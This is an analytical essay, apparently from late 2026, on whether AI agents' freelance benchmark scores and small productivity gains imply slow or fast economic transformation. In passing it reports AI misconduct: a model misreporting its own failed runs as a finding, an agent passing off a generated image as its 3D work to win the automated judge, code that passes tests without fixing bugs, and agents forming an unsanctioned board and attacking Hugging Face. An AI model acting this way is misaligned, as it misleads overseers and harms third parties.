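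The new setup makes it hard to compare the July scores with earlier ones. But Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 worked in the same setup apart from the budget, and Fable 5 succeeded on nearly twice as many projects.

Some reports, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, give Fable 5's score as 16.1%, which was an early figure. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. Descriptions of the index also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's short guide to the benchmark, *Remote Labor Index*, puts scores "in the low single-digit percentages", which was true until July.

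The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates on freelance projects stayed flat or rose slightly as the hours a professional had needed increased. METR's time horizons, by contrast, are based on the idea that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. Agents could finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a real-time game. A model with a 12-hour time horizon on software tasks therefore can't be expected to do half of all 12-hour freelance projects.

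### Assistance and replacement

Trials of assisted workers measure how much time AI saves a person who remains responsible for the result, while the index measures how often AI completes the whole project without human help. An agent that delivers an otherwise excellent floor plan with one wrong wall scores zero, even though an architect could correct it in ten minutes and save most of a day.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees, yet the researchers would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the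 models it was testing. A draft like this can still help if someone notices the mistake.

Epoch removed one task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested, including those two, met the employee standard. Part of the reason may be that the test drops tasks AI can already do.

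A simple calculation shows how an agent can keep improving for a long time without saving anyone money. Suppose a professional charges $200 for a project, as for the median project in the index. A client can first try an agent, which costs $50, and spend $20 worth of time checking the result. If the work is unacceptable, the client hires the professional after all. With a success rate of *p*, the average cost is

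$70 + (1 − *p*) × $200.

- At 2.5%, trying the agent first costs $265 on average, so the client is better off going straight to the professional.
- At 15.8% it costs $238, which is still a loss.
- At 41.3% it costs $187, a saving of about 6%.
- At 80% it would cost $110, a saving of 45%.

The client breaks even when the agent succeeds on 35% of projects. Below that, the agent adds nothing to output, even as its success rate rises fourteenfold. Real clients can use agents only for the kinds of work agents do well, such as logos or sound effects, so savings would start earlier and spread from one kind of work to the next. Small gains in trials of assisted workers therefore needn't show how close AI is to doing the work alone. The implications for timelines depend on how quickly success rates rise.

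AI can save much more time when an agent completes a whole project than when it assists a person. If a client needs only 20 minutes to check the result, human time on the project falls from 11.5 hours to 20 minutes, a factor of about 35. Cui and colleagues estimated a 26% gain in their experiments with AI-assisted developers.

### Passing a test and producing usable work

The index is expensive to run because people have to judge every result. Most coding benchmarks rely on automatic tests instead, which make agents look more capable. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives an agent real problems from open-source projects and checks whether its code passes the projects' tests. A 2025 METR study found that agents' code on 18 real tasks often worked but wasn't usable as it was.

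METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined the problem on a larger scale. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 pieces of AI-written code and would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. LeadDev reports that the share was closer to two thirds for some models.

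Maintainers can also be inconsistent or too strict, so the researchers mixed in human-written code for comparison. If maintainers accepted 70% of the human code and 35% of the AI code, the AI code would do half as well as the human code, and the 30% rejection rate for human code would be attributed to the reviewers' strictness. After adjusting for this noise, METR found that about half of the passing solutions still failed review.

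The Decoder reports that many of the rejections were for code that passed the tests but didn't fix the underlying problem, not for style. A test checks only the cases its writer thought of. If a program crashes on empty files and the test tries only an empty text file, a fix that works only for text files will pass.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write automatic tests to check one specific change, so a test may also reject a different solution that is just as good. These errors make a benchmark score too low, and METR's study couldn't detect them because it looked at code that had passed.

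The study is also less damning for AI than its headline result suggests. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so they are at least a year old. Unlike human contributors, they had no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments, and METR doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit on what they can do. The result is still good evidence that test scores overstate how much of an agent's work a project could use without further effort.

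Replacing the human judges with AI creates a similar gap. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the index and adjusted it until it accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier agents, as human judges had. On newer models, it accepted more than twice as much work as human judges did, 17.9% compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, while the actual 3D model was crude and malformed. Judges can catch this only by opening the 3D model in the right program. The automated judge did rank the AI models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for tracking progress but not for measuring how much work AI can do.

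### What the index leaves out

The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 work categories. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, such as local photography, and work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also excluded back-end programming, the part of software that users don't see, because judges couldn't easily assess it on the evaluation platform. A score of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of freelance work, let alone 41.3% of all work.

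The index also excludes tutoring, project management and anything else that requires talking to the client or working in a team. The professional who did each job supplied the brief, and the researchers checked that it contained enough information to finish the project. Real clients often leave things out or change their minds, and freelancers find out what they want by asking.

Because the test allowed no revisions, the 41.3% score could be too low or too high as a measure of usefulness. An agent told that a logo is too small might fix it in a minute and pass. But a client who asks for changes to a 3D model may find it too badly built to edit. Judges had at most 20 minutes per project and could miss some of these problems.

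Ongoing jobs are the largest omission. The median project takes about a day and a half of work and has a clear end, while an employee spends years with the same colleagues and learns things that nobody writes down. Such knowledge gave experienced developers an advantage over AI in METR's 2025 trial, but a self-contained project makes little use of it.

The index also uses a fixed set of projects, while the freelance market changes. Most of the projects with known dates were done in the five years before the index came out. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand for freelance work is shifting, that clients combine skills in new ways, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to do all current remote work would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs as they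 arise. That is plausible for an AI that scores near 100%, but when agents score 41.3%, freelancers can still move toward the work that agents do badly, and the index doesn't measure how much of that work there is.

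## What small gains today imply about when AI becomes transformative

An AI agent can now complete 41% of a set of freelance projects, while most executives say AI has had no effect on their firm's productivity. Concluding from small gains that transformative AI is far off requires the claim that gains would be larger by now if it were close. Some skeptics rely on this claim, while others expect a slow transformation for reasons that would hold even if measured gains were large.

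### What the skeptics argue

In *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2025) responded to METR's July 2025 trial, which found that AI slowed experienced developers down. He called the finding "a serious blow to generative AI's flagship use case", provided it was general and replicable. Programming was the strongest use he knew of, so if the result held, he had little reason to expect more from AI elsewhere. He repeated METR's caveats and added, "Time will tell". The result hasn't proved general, since METR's second trial pointed weakly toward a speedup and larger studies of companies found gains. Marcus did not forecast in that post when AI would transform the economy.

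Humlum and Vestergaard wrote in 2025 that their findings challenged "narratives of imminent labor market transformation", a claim about jobs and pay. Most Danish employers encouraged chatbot use, many ran their own models, and training was common, yet pay and hours hadn't changed. That was good evidence against predictions that chatbots would upend office work within two years. The two economists have since put more weight on how people's tasks are changing.

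The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more developed case for a slow transformation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect a very large effect, but over decades. They separate the invention of better AI methods from the development of products, and both from the slow process in which people and organizations change how they work. In their view, rapid progress in methods doesn't speed up the rest by much, for several reasons:

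- Mistakes are costly in many uses, so developers can extend a product only as fast as they can do so safely. This is why self-driving cars took more than two decades.
- Much of what an organization knows isn't written down, so AI products may have to improve through separate trial and error in each industry, or even in each firm.
- Reorganizing work is slow. Factories needed almost 40 years to benefit much from electricity.
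- Once AI does a task cheaply, the task loses much of its value, and people move to work that AI can't yet do.

Narayanan and Kapoor use small gains only as evidence that benchmarks mislead. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but that is weak evidence that it can practice law. Researchers who test AI with professionals doing realistic work generally find a modest benefit.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast doesn't depend on weak models. After many people found GPT-5 disappointing, their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) suggested that anyone who had moved toward their view for that reason might not have understood it. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), the economist Frey also expects productivity growth to underwhelm because AI creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided, "not because the technology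 is weak."

Some people who expect transformative AI soon also count small gains as evidence against it. Daniel Kokotajlo is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people at most intellectual work within a few years. He wrote that METR's trial had lengthened his timelines "somewhat". He and the skeptics agree that the evidence favors longer timelines, but disagree about how much it should change anyone's estimate.

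### The inference as a probability

The size of the update follows from a short calculation. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

Call a world "fast" if transformative AI arrives soon, say within ten years, and "slow" if it doesn't. Imagine 100 possible worlds, of which 40 are fast and 60 are slow, so the starting probability of a fast world is 40%. Suppose that small gains by 2026 have a 95% chance in a slow world and an 80% chance in a fast one. Small gains then turn up in 57 of the slow worlds and 32 of the fast ones. Our own world has small gains, so the probability that it is a fast one is

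32 / (32 + 57) = 36%.

The evidence has lowered the probability of a fast world by four points. Suppose instead that small gains had only a 30% chance of appearing in a fast world, because an approaching transformation would normally have raised productivity already. They would then appear in only 12 fast worlds, and the probability would fall to 12 / (12 + 57) = 17%.

| Chance of small gains by 2026 in a fast world | Probability of a fast world, starting from 40% |
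|---|---|
| 95% | 40% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 30% | 17% |
| 5% | 3% |

Someone who claims that gains "would be larger by now" is choosing a low number for the left-hand column, and the two sides' disagreement about the evidence is over that number. The corresponding number for a slow world matters much less, since anything from 90% to 100% leaves the 36% between 35% and 37%. The starting probability matters a great deal, since someone who started at 10% would end at 9% or 3%, but people disagreed about it before they saw any productivity data.

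If small gains have an 80% chance in a fast world and a 95% chance in a slow one, large gains have a 20% chance in the first and a 5% chance in the second. Large gains would then have raised the probability of a fast world from 40% to 73%. Anyone who would have taken a productivity boom as a sign that AI was about to transform the economy should therefore count its absence as at least slight evidence against that.

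Repeating the update for every disappointing study would be a mistake. Applying the 80% and 95% figures ten times in a row would bring 40% down to 11%, but that treats ten studies as independent evidence. Most of them tested similar models in the same few years. If those models were too weak to help much, that one fact explains many of the results and should count only once.

The usual replies to the skeptics are all reasons to expect small gains today even if AI will soon be transformative. Some of these reasons are much stronger than others.

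### Whether the evidence is too old

Most of the studies that found small gains tested AI that is now one to four years old. We would expect small gains from the chatbots of 2024 even if transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s. Newer tools seem to do much more. In METR's pilot, switching from one Claude model to a later one made people 1.8 times as fast. The best agent's success rate on whole freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year.

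AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* traces a 25-fold gap between Acemoglu's and Korinek's projections to whether AI's current limits in complex, context-dependent work are permanent. Both economists accept that AI already has an impact.

There is some evidence that agents affect firms in ways that chatbots didn't. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) combines 34.8 million US job postings with weekly data on AI model use through the service OpenRouter. It measures a listed company's exposure by how closely its share price moves with the use of agents. One standard deviation more exposure predicted 2.1% lower growth in job postings over the next six months and 3.2% lower growth over nine. After the release of Claude Code 2.0, which made agents much more capable, the six-month difference was 4.7%. The decline was concentrated in non-senior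 jobs. Exposure to AI use in general had no significant link to postings once the paper accounted for agents.

A share price reflects investors' beliefs about a company, and the factors that move it may also affect hiring. Fewer job postings don't show that a company produces more per worker. But the contrast between agents and other AI is what one would expect if chatbot studies had measured the wrong technology.

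Skeptics can answer that field evidence always lags behind the newest models, because a good study takes a year or more to carry out and publish. An optimist who dismisses every result for that reason leaves no way for field evidence to count against the forecast. Skeptics can also point to studies in which the tools improved and much of the gain was still lost.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analyzed 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes, task tickets and calendar entries. It compared firms that adopted AI coding assistants and agents at different times. Both tools raised coding productivity, but the gains didn't fully carry over to software output or employment. With agents, code review was the obstacle. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often ended in a request for changes.

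The age of the evidence is therefore a strong objection to arguments based on METR's 2025 trial or the Danish payroll records, but a weak one to arguments based on bottlenecks. For example, agents that wrote more code gave reviewers more work. Better agents may remove that bottleneck by reviewing code reliably themselves, but data from 2024 can't show whether they will.

### Why early exponential growth looks small

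A quantity that doubles every year is small for most of its history. Suppose AI has added 1% to output so far. In one future, that contribution doubles each year, and in another, it grows by half a percentage point each year.

| Years from now | Doubling every year | Half a point more every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 4% | 2% |
| 3 | 8% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 16% | 3% |
| 5 | 32% | 3.5% |

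Suppose AI has raised output by 1% in two economies, but the gain is growing much faster in one. A year from now the gains differ by half a percentage point, too little for an economist to tell the economies apart from the national accounts alone. After five years, AI has made one economy a third larger, while it has added less to the other than two years of normal growth. A 1% gain today is therefore weak evidence about which path an economy is on.

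In Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak applies similar reasoning to the gap between benchmarks and real work. He accepts that models face a "messiness tax" on real tasks, which are badly specified and hard to judge. But he suspects that the tax may shorten the tasks models can handle by a fixed fraction. If models can handle real tasks only a tenth as long as their benchmark results imply, and that length doubles every six months, the tax sets them back by about 3.3 doublings, or 20 months. If Barak is right, AI's usefulness trails the benchmarks by a year or two but grows just as fast.

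He isn't sure of this, and METR's finding that models' judgment lags behind their performance on checkable tasks is a reason for doubt. If AI improves more slowly at messy work, the gap will widen over time.

Barak also considers exponential automation, in which each doubling in the length of task AI can complete halves the share of an industry's tasks still left to people. AI would then go from doing half of the tasks to doing 97% of them in two years. He calls this assumption "extremely aggressive", since it ignores how long firms take to adopt what AI can do. But even if AI took over only about 9% of the remaining tasks each year, he still finds transformative growth within one to two decades.

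Skeptics answer that most small numbers never start doubling. Barak himself notes that automation over the past 80 years has been roughly linear, with the share of automated tasks growing slowly and often at a declining rate. AI would have to break with that record for its gains to grow exponentially. The 1% figure doesn't support the optimists either, because it fits both columns of the table equally well. Evidence for exponential growth has to come from elsewhere, such as the trend in what models can do or the speed of AI research.

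### Effects that may wait for a threshold

Gains can also stay small for a long time if they depend on AI reaching some minimum ability. The limit that the remaining human work sets on output has a milder version of this effect, because most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks. Even if AI did its share of the work for free, output could rise by a factor of at most 1.11 when that share is 10%, 2 when it is half, and 10 when it is 90%.

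Researchers at Google DeepMind have built a more radical version into a model of firms. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, distinguish two kinds of ability. Competence is skill at tasks such as coding or writing. Coordination is the ability to work with others without losing information or pulling in different directions. In their illustrative example, a firm with *m* members produces, per member,

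competence × e^(1.75 *m* / (1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1),

where *c* is the members' average coordination. The middle term is the benefit of dividing up the work, which grows quickly at first and then levels off. The last term is the net cost of working with more colleagues, as long as *c* is below 1. Together they give each firm a best size of 1.75 / (1 − *c*) − 1 members.

| Average coordination *c* | Best firm size |
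|---|---|
| 0.75 (most people in the example) | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16 or 17 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Doubling competence doubles output at every firm size, so the best size stays the same. But if the coordination parameter rises above 1, a larger firm always produces more per member than a smaller one, and a single giant firm of AI agents takes over in a large enough market.

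The model also gives a reason why high AI test scores don't translate into replaced workers. A firm's competence depends mostly on its weaker skill. For example, a coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of only 1.8 alone, and so does a writer with the reverse scores. Together they average 5 at both skills, so their competence is 5. An AI that scores 4 at both skills beats either of them on a test but is less competent than the pair.

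Whether change is gradual or sudden depends on how AI improves. In one run, Imas and colleagues raise AI's task skills, and a mixed firm gradually replaces its human specialists. In another, they hold those skills at 4 and raise only coordination. All twelve specialists keep working until coordination reaches about 0.85, when all-AI firms become cheaper than all-human firms and all twelve lose their jobs. This happens well before coordination passes 1, so sudden job loss doesn't require the giant firm.

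Imas and colleagues argue that AI today is at the stage before such a change. They cite research in which teams of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, and OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination among agents. In a post about the project, Imas writes that the broader economy seems "almost remarkably unchanged" despite exponential gains in what agents can do. In July 2026, however, about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation set up an unsanctioned message board, and some 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues count this as a failure because the agents acted on false beliefs instead of doing their assigned tasks, but it also shows that a large number of agents can organize themselves without help.

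The model challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest argument, which is that transformation will be delayed because existing organizations adapt slowly. In the model's sudden case, no existing organization adapts at all, because new firms undercut the old ones.

A skeptic can reply that any number of uneventful years is compatible with a threshold nobody has located. The J-curve has the same weakness. The example has fourteen people in it, and Imas and colleagues call its production function "a little 'ad hoc'". They stress that their scenarios aren't forecasts and that whether AI will pass the coordination threshold is an empirical question. In the probability calculation, a threshold raises the chance of small gains in a fast world toward 95%. This stops small gains from counting against transformation soon, but it can't raise the probability above the initial 40%.

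### What revenue shows

In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Schubert (2026) uses evidence from outside productivity studies. People are spending more and more on AI, and if that growth continues, AI will be a large share of the economy within a decade. He concedes that valuations and investment may reflect hype, but thinks it odd to assume that people who use AI every day are wrong about its value. Very long timelines would require revenue growth to slow dramatically, and he thinks those who predict such a slowdown bear the burden of proof.

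Fortune reported in November, from a securities filing, that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth had slowed to about 47%, from about 144% the quarter before. If revenue kept growing 47% a quarter, it would rise from an annualized $68 billion to about $7 trillion in three years, or roughly a fifth of US GDP. Carollo and colleagues find that companies that produce AI models already account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output.

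Yarrow Bouchard replied in the comments on Schubert's post that nobody can predict the future from such a curve. If a car kept accelerating at its present rate, it would eventually exceed the speed of light, but we know it won't because we know what limits cars. Revenue growth is consistent with an investment bubble, and also with useful but narrow AI that never becomes transformative. To choose between these possibilities, we have to explain why revenue is growing and what would stop it, which depends on the disputed question of what AI will be able to do. Another commenter, JoshYou, agreed that revenue doesn't prove that transformative AI is imminent, but thought it did rule out AI being merely the next internet or smartphone.

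Skeptics can also question whether companies are getting their money's worth from AI. The chief economist at asset manager Apollo Global wrote in October that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech", according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026). He also saw no signs of AI boosting productivity growth. He warns in Moore (2026), *Top economist warns AI is giving ‘zero financial payoff’ to many firms*, that mainstream companies are pulling back on AI spending.

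However, profits are a doubtful test of whether AI has raised productivity. If every accounting firm buys the same AI and becomes 10% more efficient, competition will push down their fees, so their clients will benefit and the firms' profits won't rise. But customers who see no return from AI eventually stop paying for it, so a lasting fall in AI spending outside the technology sector would seriously weaken Schubert's argument. For now, AI revenue is good evidence that many buyers expect AI to be useful, but it does little to show when AI will transform the economy.

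Schubert also discusses a survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked economists to assume that by 2030 AI would outperform top humans in research, coding and leadership and handle nearly all physical tasks. The economists still projected annual growth of only 3.5% by 2050. Schubert suspects that they hadn't fully absorbed the scenario. If they had, the economists would hold a purer version of the diffusion view than Narayanan and Kapoor do, because they would expect small gains almost regardless of what AI can do.

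### What survives of the skeptical case

The replies weaken the inference from small gains to long timelines, but two of the skeptics' points come through well.

Forecasts of how much AI will help people have repeatedly been too high. The experts whom METR consulted in 2025 expected developers to save almost 40% of their time, but the developers lost time. AI researchers have been too optimistic since the field began. In 1956, the organizers of the Dartmouth conference hoped that ten people could make significant progress in two months. Forecasts of how models will perform on tests, however, have recently been too low, and Cotra had to raise hers within weeks. Both records are reasons to expect test results to improve quickly and their practical value to arrive later than the results suggest.

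Second, highly capable AI won't transform the economy if it is rarely used. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in late 2025 AI was relevant to 14% of the economy's tasks and used in 10% of the instances of those tasks. By their formula for the gain in total factor productivity, even a tenfold gain in each instance would then raise productivity by only about 2% (0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 2.3, where 2.3 is the logarithm of ten). A larger effect would also require AI to be relevant to more tasks and used more often, which depends on managers, customers and regulators as well as on the models.

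Jason Furman, a former White House economic adviser, told the Chinese news outlet Yicai in July that companies fall into three groups. Some are temporarily less productive because they have assigned many people to work out how to use AI. Most haven't really used it at scale. Perhaps 10% have found out how, and those have gained a lot. Furman thinks productivity would keep rising even if the models stopped improving, because firms use only a small part of what AI can already do. Yet he is skeptical of transformation, forecasting that US productivity growth will rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

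Agents may weaken the point about use, because a firm can give work to an agent without training its whole staff on a new tool. But someone still has to give the agent access, tell it things that aren't written down, and take responsibility for its mistakes.

### Observations that would separate the two views

Repeated surveys will need to run for several more years before they can show whether AI's contribution to productivity is growing linearly or exponentially. British firms' estimate of that contribution over three years rose from just under 0.3% to about 0.5% in less than a year. Another rise of the same size would bring it to 0.7%, and another in the same proportion would bring it to roughly 0.8%, which is too small a difference to distinguish.

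Comparing heavy users with light users could give an answer sooner. If slow adoption is the main obstacle, Furman's 10% should already have large gains, and other firms should start to catch up by copying them. If bottlenecks are the obstacle, even the heaviest users' gains will level off. Repeating Chen and Stratton's study in a year would help, especially by showing whether code review at firms with agents is still slower than before. If a fast transformation is coming, that bottleneck should clear as the models improve.

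A drop in job postings is much more informative alongside sales data. If the companies that Tsyvinski finds most exposed to agents keep hiring less while selling as much as comparable firms, AI is probably doing some of the work. If their sales fall too, weak demand is the simpler explanation. AI may also displace jobs through new companies. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) paper on the debate about AI and jobs describes an "alarmed" camp that fears competition from AI-first businesses, and such competition is also how jobs disappear suddenly in the DeepMind model. Surveys of established firms would miss this, so researchers should track the share of each industry's sales going to young firms with very few employees.

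Imas recommends watching how well agents cooperate, which most benchmarks don't measure. A simple test could be to give the same project to one agent, to ten and to a hundred, and check whether output per agent rises or falls. Imas also expects AI to affect wages before employment or market structure. In the model, once AI matches the average person, specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 while everyone keeps a job. Falling pay in exposed occupations with steady employment would be an early sign.

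Freelance markets offer a direct test of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that adoption takes decades. If agents succeed at 80% of whole projects and clients still hire about as many people for that kind of work two years later, that would be very good evidence for the claim. A rapid collapse in freelancers' earnings would be strong evidence against it.

In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance because AI begins to improve itself. He added that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. METR's estimates of the pace of AI research bear on whether such a discontinuity is occurring, and its next estimate will show whether the doubling it found at Anthropic was a single step or the start of a series. If the pace doubles again and firms elsewhere still take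 years to change how they work, he will have been right about slow adoption, the part that matters most for the economy.
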